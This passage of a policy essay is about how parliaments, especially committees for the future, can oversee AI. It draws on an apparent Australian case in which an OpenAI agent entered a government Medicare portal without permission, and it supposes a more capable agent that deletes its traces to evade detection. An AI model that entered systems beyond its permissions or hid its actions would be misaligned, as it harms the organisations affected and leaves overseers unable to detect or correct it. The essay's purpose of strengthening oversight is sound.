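The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 requires an independent committee of experts to report to Parliament every year on progress, and requires the government to respond. A similar law for AI could require the national AI safety or security institute to report to the committee for the future twice a year on what the latest systems can do, which incidents it knows about and what it could not test.

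The committee would need the right to question the institute's staff without a minister's approval. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026, sits inside the industry department. In the Medicare case, it learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and only after an adviser in the minister's office asked whether anyone had contacted the institute. Such delays limit how much warning the institute can give members.

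The joint committee also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, with "employee-like access" to the companies' systems and activities. This is still a recommendation, though the weeks METR spent at Anthropic are a limited precedent.

Many members lack the expertise to judge such evidence. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) reports that parliamentarians themselves raised this problem at meetings in Geneva in July 2026, and it mentions developing countries in particular. Members do not have to test a model themselves, just as members of a finance committee do not have to audit the accounts, but they do need an adviser who can suggest what to ask next.

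At the October hearing, for example, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told members that the share of computing power the company used to improve alignment (whether its models do what people intend) had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports the figure without a starting value. An adviser might have suggested asking what OpenAI counts as alignment, what the share was a year earlier, and whether the company would publish the same figure every six months.

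Developers also shape the evidence, because they decide what to search for and what to show. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. The claim may well be true, but members had only the company's word for it. An institute with access could check how the company had searched and repeat part of the search. Where a developer refuses access, the committee can at least publish a list of what it was refused.

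### Agree on warning signs in advance

Britain has a precedent in monetary policy. When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and saying what the Bank will do. The governor cannot easily avoid writing the letter, because the threshold is a number and a separate statistics office measures inflation.

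One proposal is a similar rule for AI. It could apply when an AI agent enters a government system without permission, or when the national institute finds that a model can carry out a dangerous task it could not do before. The government would then have 14 days to tell parliament what had happened, what it planned to do and which powers it lacked. A binding rule would require a law. A resolution like those the Finnish parliament adopts would be easier to pass, but a government could answer it in general terms.

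In the Medicare case, the rule would have made little difference to the timing. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, so the report would have been due by the 29th, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on the 24th. The rule would matter more under a government that wanted to keep a breach quiet. Even in this case, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI publish nothing without mutual consent. Delaying publication can be reasonable while engineers repair a system, so the rule should allow a confidential report to the committee first.

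Officials could avoid the rule by classifying incidents as minor, so someone outside the affected agency should decide which incidents the rule covers. A duty to explain can also become routine, as the open letters probably did when British inflation stayed high in the early 2020s.

Agreeing on signs beforehand is also the best reply to the objection that parliaments are too slow. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between detecting a software weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. A parliament cannot pass a law in ten hours, but it can decide in advance who has to act in that time and what they may do, as many have done for epidemics and floods.

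### Send findings to the committee that can change the law

Since 1973 the Australian Senate has expected the government to reply to committee reports within three months. The Senate select committee on AI published its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about 16 months later. The response kept existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI, although the committee had asked for a new law dedicated to it.

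A deadline evidently does little if a minister can miss it without consequence. One possible remedy would be an automatic plenary debate that the minister must attend. A committee for the future should also have the right to put its findings on the agenda of the committee that handles the relevant bill. Members who sit on both committees can then present them.

The joint committee seemed to get a much faster result. On 12 October, six days after OpenAI's appearance, it sent the prime minister a letter with early recommendations. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) lists independent experts inside leading developers and early access to new models for security agencies, as a condition of training models in Australia. On 10 November the government announced mandatory safety and security requirements for the developers of the most capable models,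 with a new regulator to enforce them. It said the requirements were in line with the letter.

There are good reasons to doubt that the letter changed the government's mind. By 18 September, before the public knew about the Medicare breach, the government's draft national standards already included the reporting of "rogue AI" incidents (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*). *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that an adviser in the prime minister's office marked up a copy of the letter before the committee sent it. Senator David Pocock, an independent, feared that the committee was serving a political purpose, but its two chairs insisted that it worked independently. If the government helped write the advice, its agreement is weak evidence of the committee's influence.

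The new rules were also not yet law. The government had accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review of the breach, but the one on reporting is only for officials to consider a duty to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date. The government expected to introduce legislation in 2027.

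Most parliaments have no leading AI developer under their jurisdiction, but their governments can still refuse to buy from developers that do not report incidents, set conditions for selling in their markets, and join treaties such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Australia's planned requirements would apply to developers that operate in the country. The joint committee suggests that developers that train their models elsewhere could meet these requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, which would save a small country from testing every model itself.

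These tools are weaker in a small market, because a developer can withdraw its product. The joint committee heard evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions could affect Australia's access to models, even from close allies. Adopting requirements that developers already meet in a large market is therefore safer for most parliaments than inventing new ones.

### Question developers soon after an incident

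The precedent is the October hearing, where members heard from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and from Anthropic within two weeks of the public announcement. Kwon apologised, said OpenAI should have told Australia sooner, even with partial information, and supported mandatory reporting. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed. This was probably the most useful answer of the day, because it meant that Australia had relied on the developer's honesty to learn of an intrusion into its own portal.

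The government's review was a poor substitute for public questioning. The prime minister's department ran it together with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose own response was under review. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages were released in late November, but only after another senator, Fatima Payman, requested them. They showed in detail how slowly the news had travelled through the government, which OpenAI's witness could not have done.

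A committee therefore needs the power to demand documents as well as to call witnesses. It usually cannot compel witnesses who are abroad. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear, and the committee had no practical way to make him come from the United States. A small parliament might not have got Kwon to appear either. A better approach, proposed here, would be a joint video hearing with other parliaments, since a company would find it harder to refuse ten committees than one.

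Hearings can also turn into performances of outrage by members and regret by the witness. The committee could make them more useful by ending each one with a list of the company's promises and inviting the company back six months later. Members could check in April 2027, for example, whether OpenAI has introduced the live monitoring and immediate notification it promised.

An ordinary committee should normally lead these hearings because it can follow them up with a bill or questions to the minister. The committee for the future could send a member and afterwards ask whether the incident calls for a new warning sign.

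### Tell other parliaments

By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took actions that people had not intended. Members of parliament in other countries may therefore need the same answers as the Australians, without knowing that someone has already asked the questions.

Parliaments already exchange experience voluntarily. In its April 2026 motion, the Inter-Parliamentary Union asks member parliaments to name parliamentarians and staff for exchanges on AI policy and to stay in regular contact with its secretariat. The meetings in Geneva three months later were one opportunity for such exchanges. But a parliamentarian in Chile or Kenya would not have learned from general discussions of good practice what to ask OpenAI in October.

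A two-page summary after each incident would be more useful. The proposed summary could have a fixed format covering what the system did, how long the developer took to notice, whom it told, and which questions it did not answer. A committee needs no new power to send a summary that uses only public testimony. Sharing evidence from closed hearings would require the parliament's permission and perhaps the developer's.

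The most likely failure is that nobody has time to write the summary. Committees for the future are well placed to write it because their members know each other from the summits, and the committees have few other joint projects now that the summit series has apparently stalled.

### What a committee for the future could add

The Australian joint committee recommended that parliament create a standing committee on AI. Such a committee could carry out most of the steps above, with more specialised knowledge than a committee for the future. The case for using a committee for the future is therefore strongest in parliaments that already have one, or that are too small to staff a separate committee on AI. Where a parliament has both, the two committees would have to agree on which of them asks developers for evidence, or companies could choose the friendlier one.

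A committee for the future would still be useful for following questions when public attention fades. The joint committee was created for one inquiry, and without a successor, nobody in the Australian parliament has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its promises. A permanent committee can put the same question to each successive government. It can also find links between fields that a specialised committee might miss. For example, a weakness in a health statistics portal may also exist in the systems that hold land titles or court records.

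A committee for the future might also be harder for a government to steer, at least while its reports do not threaten a minister's plans. The prime minister's office presumably took an interest in the joint committee's letter because the office was about to announce a policy on the same subject. A committee for the future that pressed effectively for AI rules could expect the same attention.

A committee for the future may also give others an excuse to ignore AI risks. Ministers can say that a committee is looking into them, and other committees can stop inviting witnesses. In Finland, however, other committees have kept working on AI alongside the Committee for the Future. To reduce this problem, a committee for the future could address each finding to a named committee and publish the date by which it expects an answer.

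Australia's planned legislation would be a good test of this division of labour. An ordinary committee would examine whether the bill would have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach within days. A committee for the future, if Australia had one, could ask what the bill would achieve against a more capable agent that deleted its traces, so the developer found nothing to report.

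## Judging whether a committee for the future makes a difference

When a committee for the future helps to prevent a harm, there is usually nothing to see afterwards. Suppose a committee had asked Australian agencies about their old portals in 2024, and Services Australia had closed its own the following year. OpenAI's agent would have found nothing to break into, and the committee would have had no success to point to.

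Other effects come late and through other people. Finnish interviewees told Koskimaa and Raunio for their 2020 article that ideas from the committee's reports on welfare reform, digital education and population had later appeared in government programmes. The committee may have been the source, but a ministry or a party could have had the same ideas independently. In their 2024 article, Koskimaa and Raunio call the committee's direct impact on policy "selective at best" and say it is hard to separate the committee's effect from that of the whole foresight network. The network's effect is also hard to separate from that of ordinary policy work, because the ministries do both.

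A committee's survival is poor evidence of its impact. Finland's committee, which began as a temporary body, faced opposition in parliament throughout the 1990s, although a blog post for the United Nations University says it was so effective that it continued to answer each new government report. Koskimaa and Raunio argue instead that it survived because it threatens nobody and no politician can say publicly that the future is unimportant.

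Parliaments seldom check their committees' results. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues that the House of Commons select committees have no system for identifying their successes or learning from their failures. It also points out that an inquiry can have an impact before the committee reports. A ministry may fix a problem because it expects a question about it, and an evaluator who looks only at the final recommendations would miss such changes.

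### Do members talk more about the future?

The best quantitative evidence comes from Hanretty and Koskimaa, who measured how much individual Finnish members of parliament talked about the future in plenary debates before, during and after serving on the committee. Using speeches avoids asking members how far-sighted they are, which most would overstate. The committee attracts members who already care about the future, and following the same people over time helps account for this because their earlier speeches should show that interest.

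Hanretty and Koskimaa found that committee members say roughly one more future-focused sentence in every 300 than non-members do, a statistically significant but modest effect. For someone whose speeches are 20 sentences long, that is one extra sentence every 15 speeches. The committee has 17 of parliament's 200 members, so if everyone spoke equally often, the plenary would gain one such sentence in about 3,500 (own calculation).

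The relative size of the effect depends on how much members already talk about the future. If 5% of their sentences concerned the future, one more such sentence in every 300 would be an increase of about 7%. If 20% did, the increase would be less than 2%.

Age can also change what members talk about. *Legislators talk less about the future as they age* (2025) covers several decades of speeches in the Australian Senate and the lower houses of Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Members' focus on the future declined slowly from age 50 to 65 and faster after that. A Finnish member who joined the committee at 62 and left at 66 would probably have come to talk less about the future over those years if they had never joined, so a simple before-and-after comparison would understate the committee's effect. A change of government could bias the comparison in either direction, because members may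 join the committee just as their party enters or leaves office.

The finding is about speeches in plenary debates, which researchers can read, and does not show that the committee changed any law, budget or outcome. Members can mention 2050 to oppose a climate measure. Party discipline is also strong in Finland, so a member who had become more far-sighted would usually still vote with the party. On the other hand, Finnish members do most of their detailed work in closed committee meetings, where a change in thinking could matter more than in a speech.

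Expecting the same effect elsewhere would also be risky. Finland's committee is the oldest and most secure of its kind, and a temporary committee that meets once a month would probably do less to change how its members talk.

### Three routes from foresight to policy

Koskimaa and Raunio propose three routes by which a committee could influence policy: a broader foresight network, more accountable government foresight, and wider public involvement. They drew mainly on 18 interviews from 2019 to 2021 with senior civil servants and people from the committee. The interviewees know the committee well, but some have an interest in its reputation. Koskimaa and Raunio present the routes as a framework for later research, and they did not propose the indicators below.

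#### A broader foresight network

When a government runs foresight alone, it tends to consult the same institutes, companies and associations about subjects it already cares about. A parliamentary committee includes opposition members, and outside experts can work with it without appearing to take sides. It can also keep this network of people going after an election. One interviewee contrasted Finland with Sweden, where new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects.

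A simple indicator is the share of witnesses who did not give evidence to parliament in the previous term. Raunio, in *How to make parliaments more influential in policymaking*, observes that committees generally hear the "usual suspects", such as large associations and big companies. If a committee for the future hears the same people, it adds little to parliament's network.

There is fairly good evidence that Finland's committee influenced the country's foresight network. Koskimaa and Raunio are confident that it helped to shape the national foresight system, and they doubt that the system would have become so well established without it. But both policymakers and outside participants have felt that foresight is only weakly connected to public policy, and a large network can produce a great deal of information that no minister uses.

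Members can also take what they have learned into government. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and spring 2019 had served on the committee. One of them, Jyrki Katainen, said his two terms there had significantly affected his political priorities. Still, ambitious politicians sit on many committees, and Katainen became leader of his party while chairing this one. Six prime ministers are also too few to usefully compare those who had served on the committee with those who had not.

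In Estonia, roughly 10% of members of parliament take an active interest in the Foresight Centre's work, which is a more direct measure of use. The centre's expert council also assesses its finished analyses, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2025). This is a useful check on quality, but the experts could approve an excellent study that hardly any member had read. Parliaments should therefore also ask members, anonymously, to name a finding they have used.

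#### More accountable government foresight

A committee can require the government to explain its long-term plans in public. The best indicator of whether the committee makes a difference is the share of parliament's resolutions that receive a specific answer, in which the government says what it did or why it refused. The time the government takes to answer also matters.

Finland clearly follows its procedure in practice. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo presented the latest Government Report on the Future to the plenary himself on 21 October 2025, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 99/2025 rd* (2025). The plenary took up the committee's reply on 27 May 2026, and parliament's record shows that the government's representative could speak for five minutes.

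The two debates were 218 days apart. If AI task horizons double every four months, they grow to about three and a half times their length in that period (own calculation). Seven months is a reasonable time to examine scenarios for 2045, but any statement about what AI can do would need to be checked again before the vote.

Better procedure has also spread within the government. Since the early 2000s, ministries have published their own reviews of future problems before each election, in time for coalition talks. Koskimaa and Raunio believe the committee has pushed the whole executive to put more effort into foresight. This is plausible, but Finnish governments were moving towards long-term planning for other reasons too.

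#### Wider public involvement

The committee handles no bills, so it can experiment with ways of consulting people. In 2013 it used an online platform to collect citizens' ideas for a law on off-road traffic, and it later combined online participation with expert hearings for a report on the welfare state. It also works with schools and youth organisations.

To measure citizens' influence, the committee could record in an appendix to each report which of its conclusions changed because of what they told it. The number of such changes is a better indicator than the number of participants, which is easy to count but a poor measure of influence. The evidence for this route is the weakest of the three. Koskimaa and Raunio describe much more public engagement than in other Finnish committees, but they do not show that it changed policy or made people trust foresight more. They also note that few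 people know about the committee's work, which limits any effect on legitimacy.

### Politicians' beliefs about voters

A committee could also influence decisions by changing what members believe about voters. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada over three years. They asked them to imagine a busy bridge in very poor condition. Quick repairs would keep it open for another 10 years, while a new bridge would last at least 60 years but disrupt traffic during the five years it took to build.

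A majority chose the new bridge every year. In 2021 and 2022 the researchers described the disruption more vividly, with a long detour and frustrated residents, and support fell by about 12 percentage points. Among people who answered both versions, it fell by 11 points. Politicians who thought that voters focus on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focus on the long term. The time left until the next election made no measurable difference.

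The last result is surprising, given how often researchers blame elections for short-sighted politics. However, Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so they may have had little to fear from voters. Sheffer and his colleagues also acknowledge that electoral pressure might begin only in the last months or weeks before a vote, which a measure in years could miss. The bridge in the study was also imaginary, and it is easier to take a political risk in a hypothetical decision than in a real one.

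The other two results also need caution. The second version made the repairs quicker and the new bridge more disruptive, so the 12 points do not measure the effect of disruption alone. The 16 points are a correlation, which may arise because politicians who like long-term projects prefer to believe that voters agree with them.

If these beliefs affect decisions, their accuracy matters. In the Canadian survey, 48% of politicians leaned towards the view that voters are short-sighted, and 35% leaned the other way. King's College London's *Politicians hold pessimistic view of voters' capabilities* reports on a larger international study, in which politicians' beliefs about voters were very similar across countries. But Koskimaa and Rapeli found that Finnish citizens' political attitudes are fairly future-oriented on average, and suggest that voters may not be a significant obstacle to long-term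 policy.

Koskimaa and Rapeli also found that national policymakers in Finland are more future-oriented than local politicians whom the national foresight network has not reached. The committee may not be the reason, because national and local politicians differ in many other ways, including the problems they deal with and the kind of person who seeks each job.

A committee should study voters as well as technologies. Before recommending that an official review every AI decision on disability benefits, it could commission a survey asking whether people would accept longer waiting times in return. If most would, members have one less reason to avoid the proposal. The committee could also ask all members of parliament how far ahead they think voters look, once at the start of the term and again at the end, to see whether the answers change.

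### Testing the IPU's success stories

The IPU's *Proactive parliaments* describes what six committees have done. The IPU co-organises the committees' world summits, so it has reason to present them favourably. Judging whether a committee caused a change means checking whether the change came after the committee's proposal, whether it matches what the committee wanted, and whether it would have happened anyway.

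| Country | What the IPU reports | Reason for doubt | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | The committee secured a strategy council and a coordinating body in the 2018 law creating a science ministry | The government may already have planned both | The bill before and after the committee examined it |
| Philippines | The committee led efforts to set up futures offices in the departments of education, health and science | An energetic senator might have achieved this without a committee | Budget records, and decisions the offices have influenced |
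| Lithuania | The energy ministry produced a plan for public buildings after a resolution in May 2022 | Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, so energy independence was already urgent | The ministry's drafts from before the resolution |
| Finland | A 2023 report called for more youth participation, teaching about futures and green technology | The government may already have intended to do these things | Its annual replies, compared with its earlier plans |
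| Paraguay | The committee gave opinions on nine of 28 bills and policies | An opinion may change nothing | Later amendments that match the opinions |
| Iceland | The committee reviewed the government's AI action plan | A review may change nothing | The plan before and after the review |

Chile's case is the strongest because it concerns specific provisions in a law, which anyone can check by comparing the successive drafts. The Philippine offices are also real results, but they produce more foresight, so it is still unclear what the foresight changes.

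Lithuania's case is weaker evidence than it first appears. According to the IPU, the resolution called for more renewable energy, including green hydrogen and biomethane, but the ministry responded with a plan to make public buildings more energy efficient. The resolution may also have asked for efficiency measures, but the plan does not show that the ministry acted on the main request.

The IPU also says that the Finnish committee's resolutions contain binding requirements. Koskimaa and Raunio consider them general guidelines at best.

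The Paraguayan and Icelandic examples show only that the committees were active. A researcher could compare two versions of Iceland's AI action plan in an afternoon to see whether the committee there made a difference.

### Signs of a committee that exists only for show

Koskimaa and Raunio concede that one could see Finland's committee as a "harmless sideshow". Its output rose from about two publications a year in 2000–2004 to more than seven in 2010–2014, and its members made 39 foreign trips in seven years, but these figures do not measure whether the committee changed what any minister did.

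These signs would be more informative:

- The committee's annual report lists seminars and visitors but not the requests that the government refused.
- Nobody can remember a minister objecting to one of its findings.
- Another committee passes a bill on a subject it has studied, and it makes no attempt to comment.
- Foreign delegations know its reports better than members of its own parliament do.
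- Members stop attending, and their parties don't replace them.

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Finland's committee is highly regarded abroad and some of its meetings are poorly attended, but it also questioned an AI system well before most politicians had heard of one. Several signs together would be hard to explain away in a term when no law, budget or plan changed because of the committee.

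### A scorecard for one term

A parliament could judge its committee with the six questions in the scorecard below. The thresholds are proposals, and each parliament should set its own at the start of the term. An audit office or outside researchers should fill in the scorecard, so that the committee doesn't mark its own work. The last column applies the scorecard to the Finnish committee's work on AI between the 2019 and 2023 elections.

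| Question | Threshold | Finland's AI work, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it warn early? | It raised at least one important issue a year before most politicians were discussing it | Met: it questioned GPT-3 about 19 months before ChatGPT's release |
| Could ministers act on its advice? | At least half of its recommendations name a ministry, an action and a date | Not met in its statement on EU foresight, which left ministers little to answer |
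| Did anything change? | Drafts show that its advice changed at least one law, budget or government plan | Not shown: its effect on the EU's AI Act is very hard to trace |
| Do other members use its work? | At least a quarter of members outside the committee can name a finding they used | Unknown without a survey |
| Did it hear a wide range of people? | No sector supplies more than two-thirds of the witnesses | Not met on the AI Act: 19 of 22 experts were researchers |
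| Does it learn from its forecasts? | It publishes a list of what it got right and wrong | No such list found; it was right about machines that pass for people and wrong about general-purpose AI |

On this reading, the committee was good at noticing a new technology but much worse at getting anyone to act. That doesn't justify abolishing it, and the obvious remedy would be to let it comment on AI bills and require each recommendation to name a ministry. If draft bills still showed no change after a second term, parliament would have good reason to consider giving the work to someone else.

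A committee could improve its score by recommending what a ministry already plans to do, so the evaluator should compare each recommendation with the ministry's earlier plans. The thresholds could also discourage difficult work, because a committee that spends a term on the loss of control over advanced AI may not change any law, even if its warnings were sound.

Committees that work on AI risks should therefore count precautions as well as changes in the law. A committee that asks which public systems an AI agent could break into can record how many of those systems agencies repair or close, and set a target of, say, 80% by the end of the term. To test whether its questions led to the repairs, it could write to a randomly chosen half of the agencies straight away and to the rest six months later. If the first group had repaired far more systems by then, the committee could reasonably claim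 some of the credit. The comparison would understate the committee's effect if agencies in the second group heard about the letters and started repairs early.
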